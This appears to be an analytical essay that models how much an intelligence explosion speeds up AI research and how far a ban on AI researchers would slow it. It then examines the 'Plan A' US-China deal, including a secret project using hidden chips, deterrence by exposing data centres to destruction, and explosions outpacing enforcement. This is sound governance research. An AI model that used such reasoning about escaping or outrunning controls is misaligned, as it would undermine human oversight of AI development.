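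The survey that Kokotajlo and Lifland rely on compares people with people, so it can't show how much a mind beyond the human range would contribute. Lifland told Filan (2026), in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that a fast intelligence explosion would probably come from improving taste. The most important thing to know is how quickly taste improves as AIs become more capable in general, which he said "essentially hasn't been studied at all, publicly at least". He suggested testing how well AIs predict the results of experiments. Anthropic has made a start by comparing its models' research decisions with those of its staff, but the comparison covers individual choices, not whole research programmes.

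### Working together

Better coordination could make a large AI workforce more useful than the exponents imply. A researcher whom Forethought interviewed thought human companies lose a great deal because some staff work on things of doubtful value and too much information has to pass through a few executives. A company of AIs that solved these problems could gain a lot, though the researcher suspected that most progress comes from exceptional experiments that companies would run anyway. Trammell expects a large one-time improvement when AIs take over the research. New copies can start with everything the existing ones know, and they can exchange code and results without years of training.

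Patel was more doubtful. He said that no human bureaucracy has worked very efficiently from the start, and that people took a very long time to invent institutions such as the joint-stock company. Alexander answered that companies would train AIs to cooperate, whereas evolution mostly rewarded people for passing on their own genes. That training might produce very cooperative AIs, but they would still have to learn how to organise 200,000 researchers. They could learn this faster than people because they can reorganise and try again within days.

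The AIs would also resemble one another. Trammell remarks that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that a lack of diversity would reduce progress to about half of what it would otherwise be, with a range from a quarter to 95%. They estimate that 30 times as many researchers would triple progress, so this loss would cancel more than half of that gain. Human researchers would not have this weakness after a ban. Trammell expects that AI teams could eventually become more diverse than human ones, because an artificial neural network is easier to change than a brain.

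### Adding up the parts

Forethought also uses the Cobb-Douglas form to divide the advantage into parts, with an exponent of 0.5 on labour and a parallelisation exponent of 0.6 on the number of researchers. Making researchers 30 times as fast then makes progress 5.5 times as fast, while having 30 times as many makes it 2.8 times as fast. The last column below applies the same labour exponent, but a parallelisation exponent of 0.3, to the figures in Greenblatt and Lifland's comparison.

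| Advantage of the AIs | Kokotajlo and Lifland | Forethought | Greenblatt and Lifland's numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 7 (30-fold) | 5.5 (30-fold) | 7.1 (50-fold) |
| Number | 3 (30-fold) | 2.8 (30-fold) | 1.8 (50-fold) |
| Quality | 2.5 | Same as people | Left out |
| Lack of diversity | About 0.5 | Left out | Left out |
| Total | 26 | 15 | 13 |

Speed contributes the most in all three columns. Greenblatt's best guess of 20 for the last company would leave a factor of about 1.6 for its researchers' higher quality, although he did not calculate it that way.

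Multiplying separate guesses can easily give too high a total. When Kokotajlo and Lifland listed every way in which AIs that match the best human researchers might speed up progress and multiplied the effects, they got a factor of 417, which they rejected as too high. The researchers Forethought interviewed gave estimates for each source of improvement that multiplied to an average of 14, compared with 5 when they estimated the whole effect directly. The savings probably overlap. For example, stopping a bad experiment early saves nothing if a researcher with better judgement would never have started it.

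The published estimates of the whole effect differ partly because they describe different AIs and measure different kinds of progress:

| Estimate | AI researchers | What speeds up | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought, interviews | 30 copies of each employee, 30 times as fast | All AI progress, with compute still growing | 2 to 20 |
| Forethought, simulation | The same | Software progress, compared with 2020–2024 | 2 to 32, median 8 |
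| Kokotajlo and Lifland | Match the best people at coding, 30 times as many and as fast | Software progress | 5 |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | Match the best people at all AI research, 30 times as many and as fast | Software progress | 25 |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | Far better than the best people, 30 times as many and as fast | Software progress | 250 |

In the Forethought interviews of March 2024, the researchers first imagined how the AI copies would have changed one of their own projects, then estimated how quickly the copies could achieve 3, 10 and 30 years of ordinary progress. Most said the time needed to run experiments would be the main limit, and one said experiments already had to wait for chips. They expected the largest gains in small experiments, where writing the code takes most of the time, and some pointed to work that needs little compute, such as finding better prompts or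 adapting existing models to special tasks.

The researchers' figures are for all AI progress, so they understate the effect on software. If software normally accounts for half of progress and compute keeps growing at its usual rate, software has to improve 9 times as fast for overall progress to be 5 times as fast. The range of 2 to 20 becomes 3 to 39 for software. However, the researchers were picturing a company that gets more chips every year, and they might have given lower figures for one that doesn't. Forethought found all five researchers through its interviewers' professional networks and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly rapid progress.

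Forethought's simulation gives a median speed-up of 8, although the methods Forethought considers mostly give factors between 10 and 28 for AIs as good as the people they replace. Forethought chose lower values to be cautious, and because less capable AIs would probably have found many of the easy improvements before full automation. The speed-up is relative to the pace of 2020–2024, so if partial automation had already doubled that pace, full automation would add only another factor of 4. A ban would also take away the earlier AI help, so 8 is a better guide to the slowdown from a ban than to the speed-up from full automation.

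Kokotajlo and Lifland come even closer to the thought experiment, because their multiplier is almost exactly the slowdown factor. It compares an AI project with the same project if it were not allowed to use AI to improve its algorithms, with no large increase in compute in either case. In their median forecast, people without AI help would need 19 years to get from AIs that match the best researchers to AIs that are far better, while the AIs would need about four months. They use the comparison to forecast dates, not to argue that a large slowdown proves a large speed-up. Their multipliers are forecasts, so they can't provide independent evidence for the argument's first step.

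The AI Futures Project has since become more cautious about some of this. Its *AI Futures Model*, which replaced the earlier forecast in December 2025, predicts that AIs will fully automate coding about three to five years later than the previous model did. An important reason is that it predicts a smaller speed-up from AIs before that point. This does not directly lower the estimates for AIs that do all the research. Lifland told Filan that his median time from fully automated coding to superintelligence was two years, compared with about one year in the 2025 forecast, with a roughly one in five chance that it takes around ten years or more. Those times also depend on how much progress is needed, so we can't turn them into a new multiplier.

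The agreement between the figures of 15, 20 and 25 is weaker evidence than it seems, because the estimates aren't fully independent. Kokotajlo and Lifland use Forethought's interviews for one of their estimates, Forethought uses their work, and the company Greenblatt describes has about as many AIs, running at about the same speed, as the one in *AI 2027*. Much of the evidence comes from five interviews, a survey of eight of the forecasters' friends and a few informal polls. Forethought's model also sets σ to 1, which rules out a hard limit from compute. With σ at 0.5 and equal weights, no AI workforce could be more than twice as fast as the human one, and a factor of two is the bottom of Forethought's range.

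A slowdown factor of about 5 to 25 therefore seems reasonable for AIs that match good human researchers, unless limited compute keeps it lower. For AIs well beyond the human range, the factor depends mostly on how much better than people they can be at choosing experiments. The estimate of 250 for these AIs is little more than an extrapolation from a survey about human staff.

### Learning the AIs' work

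Right after a ban, people would be slower than any of these factors suggests. This is an inference, because nobody seems to have studied a handover of research from AIs to people. In the invented timeline, the AIs made about 13 software doublings in a year, which would have taken the staff six and a half years. Even with clear notes, the staff would have to learn several years' worth of new methods before they could improve on them. They would also have to understand a great deal of code that no person wrote.

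The returning staff's research taste would also be out of date. One reader of Greenblatt and Lifland's post argued that researchers acquire taste mainly by running experiments. The staff would have run theirs on the models of 2030, so some of their instincts would be wrong for the models they inherited. Small tests could correct many of these mistakes within weeks. Learning how the largest models behave would take longer, because a three-month training run gives researchers at most four results a year.

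The company would also have to rebuild its teams. Some of the original staff would have moved to other jobs, and those who came back would have to decide who was responsible for what and which projects to continue. AIs taking over from people would have much less of this work to do if Trammell is right that new copies can share what the others know from the start.

Handing research back to people causes a temporary loss while they learn, on top of the lasting slowdown. Suppose the AIs were making 16 doublings a year and the people eventually reach 1, a lasting slowdown of 16 times. For the first six months, while they are learning, the people work at a quarter of their eventual pace, so progress is 64 times slower than it was under the AIs. Over the first year it is about 26 times slower, and over three years about 18 times slower. The company loses the equivalent of four and a half months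 of progress at the full human pace, and that loss doesn't grow however long the ban lasts.

Some of the extra work might never go away. If the inherited software were so complicated that a quarter of the staff had to spend all their time keeping it running, only 3,000 people would be left for research. With a parallelisation exponent of 0.7 and an exponent of 0.5 on labour, progress would be about 10% slower, and the slowdown factor would rise from 16 to nearly 18. That increase would count towards the lasting slowdown for as long as the company kept the software. The staff could replace it with something simpler, but they would lose any extra efficiency the AIs' version had provided.

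## Would diminishing returns leave human companies slower than before?

Once the returning staff have learned the AIs' methods, they still have to find new improvements, and the AIs will already have made most of the easy discoveries. In the invented timeline, people then work at half their old pace. The evidence on diminishing returns suggests a larger drop, although diminishing returns do not by themselves change the slowdown factor.

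### Why steady progress needs more researchers

Economists first studied this problem in whole economies. In many early models of research-driven growth, a larger research workforce permanently raised the economy's growth rate. In *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, Jones (1995) argued that the record of industrialised countries does not fit this prediction. In his modified model, long-run growth depends on how fast the population grows, because steady progress requires ever more researchers.

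The usual explanation is that people find the easier ideas first. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples from AI research, neither of which can be discovered again: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measured diminishing returns by treating growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their average productivity. In the industries, products and firms it studied, research effort rose substantially while productivity fell sharply. Doubling the density of computer chips had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If progress is proportional to the number of researchers, a staff of the 1970s size working on recent chips would need more than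 36 years for a doubling that once took two. Human companies would be in a similar position after a ban, because they would be working on far more advanced technology with no more staff than before.

### Why harder discoveries cancel out

We can add this effect to the production function with one more term:

g = S^(−β) × F^λ

Here g is the rate of software progress, S is the software level, and F now stands for the research effort that labour and compute jointly produce. All three equal 1 for the human company just before automation. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, making software four times as good halves the rate of further progress. The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort, and λ is 1 in the earlier examples.

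The slowdown factor compares AIs and people at the same software level, so S^(−β) cancels:

g(AIs) / g(people) = (F(AIs) / F(people))^λ

If the AIs supply 256 times the research effort and λ is 0.5, the slowdown factor is 16, whether software is at its 2030 level or 8,000 times better. After a ban, people would face the harder discoveries that the AIs had left, but the AIs would face the same ones if they carried on, so this cannot explain why people would be slower than the AIs. If σ is not 1, better software can still change the factor indirectly, by reducing the resources each experiment needs.

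The cancellation also assumes that people can solve any of the harder problems if they have enough time. Tadepalli criticises the standard growth model for letting enough weak researchers replace any strong one. It implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If superhuman AIs leave behind problems that no number of people could solve, the slowdown factor grows. If people could find only a tenth of the improvements that the formula predicts, a factor of 16 would become 160, and if they could find none, human progress would stop.

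A different problem arises if software approaches its limit. No program could make a pocket calculator think like a top scientist, so there must be a limit to what a fixed number of chips can do. In its simulation, Forethought puts this limit 6 to 16 powers of ten above the training efficiency of the first AIs that can automate all AI research. Training such an AI might take 10²⁸ calculations, while a human brain performs perhaps 10²⁴ in a lifetime of learning, which leaves about four powers of ten of possible improvement, give or take two. Forethought adds another 4 to 10 for better data and for learning methods that improve on the brain's, and describes much of this as guesswork. The 13 doublings in the timeline use up about four powers of ten.

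Near the ceiling, both groups would make almost no progress. If the AIs made 0.16 doublings a year and people made 0.01, the slowdown factor would still be 16, but the ban would reduce progress by only 0.15 doublings a year. Observers might hardly notice the change, even if the AIs had been contributing a great deal a few months earlier.

### Does the old speed return?

Suppose the AIs make software 1,000 times as efficient before the ban, and that β and λ are both 0.5. After the ban, the same number of people do the research with the same chips as before automation, so F goes back to 1. Their pace is 1,000^(−0.5), or about 1/32 of what it was then. A company that used to double its software efficiency twice a year would need almost 16 years to double it once.

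This calculation gives people no benefit from cheaper experiments, which is reasonable if only near-frontier experiments matter. If smaller experiments are just as useful, the same chips can now run 1,000 times as many of them, and research effort becomes

F = L^0.5 × (C × S)^0.5

F then rises about 32-fold, which makes progress 5.6 times as fast as in the first calculation. The human pace is therefore about 1/5.6 of the old one, or one doubling every 2.8 years.

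Hiring could not realistically make up the difference. If the number of chips stayed fixed and experiments needed as much compute as before, the company would need a million times as many people to regain its old speed, or 4 billion for a company with a staff of 4,000. Even if experiments needed less compute, it would need 4 million people.

The timeline has 13 doublings instead of the ten in this example, so with the same exponents people would be about 90 times slower than in 2030, or 9.5 times slower if experiments were cheaper. By these estimates, the timeline's figure of half the old pace was too high.

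People could also end up faster than before. When experiments get cheaper, the human pace changes by a factor of S^(λ/2 − β), which is greater than 1 if λ > 2β. The extra experiments would then more than make up for discoveries being harder.

The right calculation depends on how β was estimated. Better software was already making experiments cheaper in the years that researchers study. An estimate that compares only the growth in researchers with the improvement in software credits people with gains that came from cheaper experiments, which makes discoveries look easier than they were. In this example, a true β of 0.5 would look like 0.25. If a historical estimate of this kind gives 0.5, the answer is 1/32, because also using the second formula would count the benefit of cheaper experiments twice.

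The growing supply of chips also helped researchers in those years. In the basic case, a company's chips are fixed after a ban, so historical estimates of β may be too low.

### Estimates of the returns to research

Most published work estimates the ratio λ/β, which forecasters call the returns to research effort, r. It is the number of times the software level, S, doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If AIs do all the research, their labour grows in proportion to S, and compute does not limit progress, the pace is proportional to S^(λ − β). The feedback loop therefore speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

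Forethought's 2025 paper on the software feedback loop, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates this with an AI that writes one research paper a month. The first two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and progress accelerates. In the first case r is about 0.6, and in the second about 1.7.

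To estimate r from real research, Eth and Davidson rely mainly on work by Epoch AI, including *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024). The table combines their central figures with the published ranges.

| Field | Central estimate of r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Learning by trial and error (reinforcement learning) | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
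| Programs for logic puzzles (SAT solvers) | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming, a method of optimisation | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.1 (95% range) |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 | None given |

The last figure, 4, is the roughest. It is the yearly efficiency gain of the typical family of algorithms on large problems (28%) divided by the yearly growth in the number of American programmers and computer science graduates (about 7%). *Estimating Idea Production* warns that dividing growth rates in this way probably overestimates the returns in computer chess substantially. The central estimate for chess, the field with the best data, is below 1.

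Eth and Davidson put the most weight on the estimate from image recognition. They raise it to a range of about 1 to 4 because it covers only training efficiency, not new capabilities or improvements made after the main training run. They then lower the range to about 0.5 to 2 to account for a fixed number of chips, so they think an explosion is plausible but are not confident of it.

Forethought's later simulation makes similar corrections one at a time:

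- It starts from 1.4 and doubles it to 2.8, because more efficient training also allows more capable AIs.
- Improvements after the main training run raise it to about 4.
- Without growth in compute for experiments, it falls to 3.
- It falls again to 1.7 because researchers can no longer pick off the easy discoveries that come with each larger scale of hardware.
- Returns will probably worsen before AIs take over the research, which brings it to 1.2.

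The result is close to the starting figure only because large upward and downward corrections nearly cancel. Each correction is partly a guess, and slightly different corrections would put r below 1. Forethought therefore uses a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r and estimates about a 60% chance that progress accelerates at first.

Eth and Davidson also signed the paper by Chan and colleagues, which uses newer estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill instead of the figures above. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9 across three areas of AI research, but two of the three 90% ranges extend below 1. At the average of the central estimates, each doubling would take about 76% as long as the last. If r stayed constant and nothing else slowed progress, a pace of one doubling every 4.5 months would rise tenfold in about a year and a half.

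Chan and colleagues conclude that diminishing returns probably would not prevent an explosion, but they stress how limited the data are. Rapid growth in compute probably makes the estimates of r too high, while leaving out improvements made after the main training run makes them too low. Ho and Whitfill measure research labour by counting people who have published in a field, which could bias the result in either direction. Eventually, r must fall below 1 because progress will run into physical limits.

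We could not work out how slow people would be after a ban even from a good estimate of r, because that depends on β alone. When software and research effort both grow at steady rates, r is one growth rate divided by the other. An r of 1 is equally consistent with β and λ both being 0.5 or both being 0.2. After a thousandfold improvement, with no allowance for cheaper experiments, people would be 32 times slower in the first case and 4 times slower in the second.

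The published values of β differ even more. Forethought's median assumptions imply a β of 0.25. But its measure of software includes gains in capability and doubles about every three months rather than every six, so a thousandfold gain in training efficiency is about a millionfold gain on this measure. People would again end up at about 1/32 of their old pace. Forethought is also unsure how much extra parallel labour helps. With r still at 1.2, its range for that effect would put people anywhere from 1/5.6 to 1/1,000 of their old pace.

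Chan and colleagues use average values of 1.01 for β and 1.40 for λ, which, taken literally, would also leave people about 1,000 times slower. But a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the research effort makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to reconcile with the usual losses from working in parallel. The exact figure therefore deserves little trust, but all of these values imply that the old speed would not return with the same staff and chips.

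### Two kinds of improvement

Tadepalli argues that a single r obscures an important distinction between capability and efficiency. AIs gain capability when they learn to do research tasks that previously only people could do. They gain efficiency when they get more done with the same computing power on tasks they have already taken over. In his model, with compute and human staff fixed, progress keeps accelerating only if the returns to capability and the returns to efficiency are each above 1.

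If efficiency improves fast enough but capability doesn't, the tasks left to people limit the speed of research. With the values he uses, AIs that can do half of the tasks could make research at most about 6 times as fast, however many copies the company ran. AIs that can do 90% of the tasks would raise this limit to about 370 times. If capability improves fast enough but efficiency doesn't, the company has to spread the same amount of AI labour over more and more tasks.

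Tadepalli estimates the returns for efficiency by dividing its growth rate by the growth rate of research staff at leading companies. The result is 1.07, barely above the threshold. For capability, he combines METR's measurements of the longest tasks that AI systems can complete with data on how much work comes in tasks of each length. From these, he estimates that AIs take over about 60% of the remaining human work each time the maximum length doubles. After allowing for the part of this trend that comes from growing compute, he gets returns of 3.45.

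Tadepalli then drew the inputs at random from plausible ranges 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws, and efficiency had the lower returns in 80%. He warns that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion. The data on efficiency are especially weak. One of his four sources gives a rate of progress about a tenth of that in the others.

His condition fits the period before the thought experiment better than the explosion itself, because people always keep some of the tasks in his model, whereas the superhuman AIs do all the research. With no human tasks left, the capability condition would no longer apply, and the outcome would depend on efficiency, where the estimated returns are closest to 1. The model also leaves out compute for experiments and counts research taste beyond the human range only as a gain in efficiency, so we can't use it to estimate how much exceptional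 taste would help AIs that have already automated everything.

### A large speed-up that fades

Because r affects only what happens after AIs take over research, someone can expect them to make it eight times as fast in their first month and still expect it to slow down after that. Forethought cites Erdil and a colleague, Barnett, as doubting that a software explosion would last beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms, which is little more than three doublings.

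Eth and Davidson give an example where r is 0.7. The first doubling takes a month and each later one takes 35% longer, so the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Despite this slowdown, software improves about 30-fold in just under a year. They think this is roughly comparable to how much leading AI systems now improve each year from software and hardware combined.

The parallelisation penalty, which that example omits, makes the pace change more gradually. The table below includes the penalty and compares two values of r. It uses the median speed-up of 8 and the other median values from Forethought's simulation, but leaves out the ceiling. Speeds are multiples of the human pace before automation, at which a thousandfold gain in training efficiency would take five years.

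| | r = 1.2 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| AIs' speed when they take over | 8 | 8 |
| Time to make training 1,000 times as efficient | 5.5 months | 20 months |
| AIs' speed by then | 16 | 1.4 |
| People's speed after a ban at that point | 1/32 | 1/373 |
| Slowdown factor | 505 | 505 |

When r is 0.7, the explosion has almost died out after 20 months, and the AIs make progress only 1.4 times as fast as people used to. But a ban would slow progress by the same factor as when r is 1.2 and AI progress is still accelerating. The two cases differ only in β, which cancels out of that factor, so we can't tell from a large slowdown whether AI progress was speeding up or slowing down when the ban began.

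The slowdown factor is far larger than the original speed-up of 8 because, by Forethought's measure, AI labour has grown about a millionfold since the takeover. The simulation sets σ to 1. If σ were lower, both the speed-up and the slowdown could be much smaller.

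## What would a real ban do?

Existing proposals would stop an intelligence explosion before it started, and they would leave AIs plenty to do. The most detailed is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 with the subtitle "Plan A". Its six authors, including Kokotajlo, Greenblatt and Lifland, offer it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040.

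### What Plan A forbids

According to 80,000 Hours, the deal prohibits rapid intelligence explosions driven by automated AI research and requires companies to publish their research. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the two governments would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and move existing ones into data centres that both sides can inspect. They would also limit how capable AIs may become, and both countries would raise that limit at the same rate.

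Companies can keep looking for better algorithms, but a joint body called the Consortium decides which ones are too dangerous to use. The number of chips keeps growing, so most of the improvement in AI is supposed to come from hardware.

AIs also keep doing research. In the mid-2030s the ceiling stops rising at about the level of the most brilliant people, and huge numbers of these AIs work on alignment, the problem of making AIs reliably do what people intend. Alexander expects tens of billions of researcher-years of this work. Some of it would probably also make AIs more capable. If only a millionth of 10 billion researcher-years did, that would be 10,000 researcher-years, as much as a company with 4,000 researchers does in two and a half years.

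A real ban would also differ from the thought experiment in its timing. The thought experiment removes the AIs after an explosion, when they are strongest, so progress falls by the slowdown factor, which was 16 in the invented timeline. A ban just before an explosion would prevent only the initial speed-up, which was a factor of 5. Nobody would see progress slow down, because it would continue at about the previous month's pace.

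### How fast would AI improve under the deal?

By Alexander's account, the date of 2040 came from working backwards from how long such a deal could last, rather than from estimating how quickly human researchers could reach superintelligence. Arms treaties tend to collapse within a few decades, and the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. Each country might also hide about 1.5% of its chips, and by the authors' calculation, a secret project using them would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. Meanwhile, better chips and algorithms would gradually make it possible to train dangerous AIs on equipment that nobody could track. Within those limits, the two countries go as fast as they can without compromising on safety.

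The estimate for secret projects is uncertain. *Additional research for Plan A*, a follow-up by the project, reports that many team members had different intuitions about it.

The planned growth in hardware, which Davidson quotes in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, gives a rough idea of the pace. The stock of compute grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, then by 25% to 100% a year until 2040. That is about 2.3 doublings a year at first and 0.7 later. The human company in the timeline started at 2 software doublings a year, and a stock of chips that triples every year adds another 1.6, for a total of 3.6. If software stood still under the deal, and companies used the same share of their chips for training, AI would therefore improve at about two-thirds of that pace until 2033 and a fifth of it afterwards.

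So the "more historic pace" that Kokotajlo wants would include several years in which hardware grew faster than it does now. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with him, say the economy would still roughly double every year even at that pace.

Software might keep improving. Publishing all research is supposed to weaken the incentive to find better algorithms, because a company could not keep a discovery to itself, but researchers also like to publish. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one participant argued that most past advances came from freely shared research, including the paper that introduced the transformer. Another reported that Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the plan, had accepted a similar point and agreed that any slowdown in algorithms would have to come mostly from regulation.

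A critic in the same discussion doubted that regulators could slow progress by more than a factor of two. He imagined an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a new training dataset. The company's model seems slightly smarter, though standard tests don't show it. The American regulator has 200 staff and a long list of other complaints. By the time it opens talks with its Indian counterpart, companies in Europe and America have copied the method.

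Someone also has to decide how quickly to raise the ceiling. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan describes in great detail how to make chip use visible but contains no procedures for making decisions. Without them, the pace would depend on whatever the governments could agree on at the time.

### When AIs remain as tools

A real rule might let people keep using AIs as tools, unlike the ban in the thought experiment, and progress could then be much faster than the human pace. Suppose a project takes a team of people 100 days, and the rule reserves 10 days' worth of that work for them, such as choosing the experiments and interpreting the results. If AIs do the rest instantly, the project takes 10 days, so progress can be up to ten times as fast as with people alone. People still make all the important decisions, but they spend the whole week on them instead of half a day.

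In practice, the AIs would also take some time. In the timeline, the AIs of December 2031 are 16 times as fast as the people who replace them. If that is true of every task, the AIs finish their 90 days of work in 5.6 days and the whole project takes 15.6 days, so progress is 6.4 times as fast as with people alone. This partial ban would therefore slow progress by a factor of 2.5, compared with 16 for a complete ban.

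The human share of the work limits progress more as AIs get better. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that AIs far beyond the best people would make progress at 250 times the human pace. Under the partial ban, the project would then take 10.4 days, nearly all of it human work, which is 26 times as long as it would take without the ban.

The 10% is a share of the time people would take to do the work unaided, so a rule that sounds strict may reserve very little of the work for people. A rule that people must approve every experiment would still allow progress up to 100 times as fast if approving experiments used to take up 1% of researchers' time. It would allow even faster progress if people simply approved whatever the AIs recommended.

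The effect of a ban also depends on which tasks it covers. By Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimates for AIs as good as the best people, a ban that still allowed AI coding would slow progress by a factor of 5 instead of 25.

### Jones's model of bottlenecks

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones (not the Jones who wrote the 1995 paper on growth) gets much higher limits for partly automated research. In his model, machines do some of the many research tasks and people do the rest, and a parameter θ determines how much the slowest tasks hold back the others. Setting θ to −1 is equivalent to setting σ to 0.5, and gives the kind of average used in Amdahl's law.

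Jones supposes that machines account for a third of the research budget at first. If AI took over 90% of the tasks people do now, and machines became infinitely productive at all their tasks, progress would be 225 times as fast. If AI took over only 25%, progress would be 4 times as fast. The simple Amdahl calculation gives limits of 10 and 1.3 times as fast.

Jones's limits are higher because he lets the laboratory move its staff and money. Once AI has taken over 90% of the human tasks, everyone can work on the remaining 10%. Each of those tasks then has ten times as many people and goes ten times as fast, so the human part of the work takes a hundredth of the time. The machines' third of the time also disappears, which makes the whole process another 1.5 times as fast. The laboratory can also spend the machines' third of the budget on more people, which adds a further factor of 1.5 and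 brings the total to 100 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 225.

The factor of 100 is too high for AI research. With the parallelisation exponents of 0.3 to 0.7 used earlier, ten times as many people provide only 2 to 5 times the labour, which reduces the factor to between 20 and 50.

AI research also needs experiments, which take up chips no matter how clever the AIs are. Jones similarly points out that greater intelligence does not replace telescopes or particle accelerators. If experiments on a fixed number of chips make up the machines' third of the time, progress can be at most 3 times as fast. The last column of the table shows his model adapted to that case, with a fixed human staff who can move freely between tasks.

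| Share of human work that people must still do | Amdahl's law, people stay on their old tasks | Jones's model | Jones's model adapted to fixed staff and chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.3 | 4 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 2 | 9 | 2 |
| 10% | 10 | 225 | 2.9 |
| 1% | 100 | 22,500 | 3 |

All of these figures are upper limits on the pace of progress, relative to the pace before AI took over any of the human tasks. In the last column, reserving 10% of the work for people gives almost the same limit as reserving 1%, because experiments limit the pace either way. In Jones's own version, the size of the reserved share makes an enormous difference.

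Jones also calculates that, with θ at −1, AI would have to take over roughly half of the human tasks for progress to become ten times as fast. A government that wanted to rule out a tenfold speed-up would therefore need to reserve about half of today's human research work for people, or about 70% if bottlenecks were weaker, with θ at −0.5. A rule that only kept people in charge of final decisions would reserve far less.

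Some evidence supports a θ of −1. Jones cites a study he co-wrote that estimated θ for hundreds of fields of science and technology. It was below zero in all of them and about −1 in the median field. But the study looked at differences between the people in research teams, so it is only indirect evidence of what happens when machines improve. Jones also notes that a computer does in a minute a calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet his field, economics, has not advanced nearly as dramatically.

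### What people would inherit and add

After a ban, models would keep improving for a while thanks to methods that AIs had already found. In the timeline, the AIs make about 4 software doublings in the last three months before the ban. A full training run also takes about three months, so no finished model would include all of those improvements. People could use them in a new run in January 2032 and release the model in the spring. By then people would have made only a quarter of a doubling themselves, but the slowdown would not yet be visible in the released models.

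Some existing methods might also become more useful as training runs grew. Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the measured efficiency gains up to 2023 came from methods that help more at larger scales. If that continues, the growth in chips under Plan A could raise measured software efficiency even if nobody discovered anything new.

Plan A would also build up a public stock of methods that companies were not allowed to use. This would be most dangerous if one of those methods worked with very few chips. One participant in the discussion of the plan thought researchers would probably publish such a method. A comment in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* replies that there have rarely been sudden leaps from new designs that need far less compute than the leading models.

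The human workforce could grow too, but this would not help much. A company that hired 20% more researchers every year would have about six times as many after ten years. With a parallelisation exponent of 0.7 and an exponent of 0.5 on labour, it would progress only 1.9 times as fast.

Extra chips might help more. If human progress rises with the square root of compute, as Greenblatt assumes, 100 times as many chips would let people make progress 10 times as fast. That could make up for much of the slowdown from discoveries being harder to make after an explosion. But if experiments are useful only when they are almost as large as the largest training runs, and those runs grow as quickly as the supply of chips, the extra chips wouldn't speed people up at all.

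### What if the deal failed?

More chips would also speed up any intelligence explosion that broke the ban. This is Davidson's main objection to Plan A. He compares the growing stock of chips to dry wood piling up inside a city with a fire outside its gates. Forethought calculates that the world's compute would grow about 100-fold between 2030 and the start of 2033, and about 100-fold again by 2040.

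The plan estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about 5 times as fast. A hundredfold increase by 2033 is two factors of ten, so an explosion then would be 5 × 5 = 25 times as fast as one in 2030. By 2040 compute would have grown by four factors of ten, making an explosion roughly 600 times as fast (5⁴ = 625). An explosion that would have lasted a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and perhaps a single day in 2040.

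The exponents in Greenblatt's estimate about export controls give a similar figure of about 5.6. Greenblatt co-wrote the plan, so this is not independent support.

People benefit less, because extra chips give them more experiments but no more researchers. The gap between permitted and forbidden research would therefore widen as the number of chips grew, even if neither the people nor the AIs became any more skilled:

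| | Compute | Speed of human research | Speed of an AI-driven explosion | Growth in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Start of 2033 | 100 | 10 | 25 | 2.5 |
| 2040 | 10,000 | 100 | 625 | 6.25 |

Each column shows growth since 2030, using the square-root assumption for people and the paper's factor of 5 for AIs. A slowdown factor of 16 in 2030 would become 40 by 2033 and 100 by 2040. With σ at 0.5, the gap would widen much more, as in the earlier example where compute grew 100-fold. It would also be wider if regulators held software progress below what people could achieve.

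The figure of 600 is much less certain than 25, because it assumes the same rule still holds after compute has grown 10,000-fold. If steps that have to happen one after another took up just 1% of a year-long explosion, the explosion would take more than three and a half days however many chips there were.

Davidson says the objection is most troubling for people who think a lack of compute would prevent an intelligence explosion. If they are right, there might have been no explosion in 2030 without the chips Plan A would supply. He adds that someone who already thinks an explosion in 2030 would almost certainly end in disaster has less reason to worry about making it faster.

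Even if the deal held, but regulators could only halve the pace of automated research, in line with the critic's doubts about the Indian company, additional chips would cancel out that slowdown in about seven months at the planned rate of growth.

The proposal is to deter both countries from breaking the deal. Each country keeps nearly all of its data centres where the other can destroy them, with the American ones in Mongolia and the Chinese ones in Canada. The chips also stop working unless the rival country keeps sending them permission to continue. This deterrent only works if the rival can react before the explosion is over. A three-day delay would hardly matter if the explosion took a year, but it would be far too long if it took a day.

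Davidson, who raised the problem with the authors before they published, doubts that governments would react so quickly, or at all. A country that destroyed its rival's data centres would expect to lose its own. He suggests that governments could eventually hand the decision to highly reliable AI systems.

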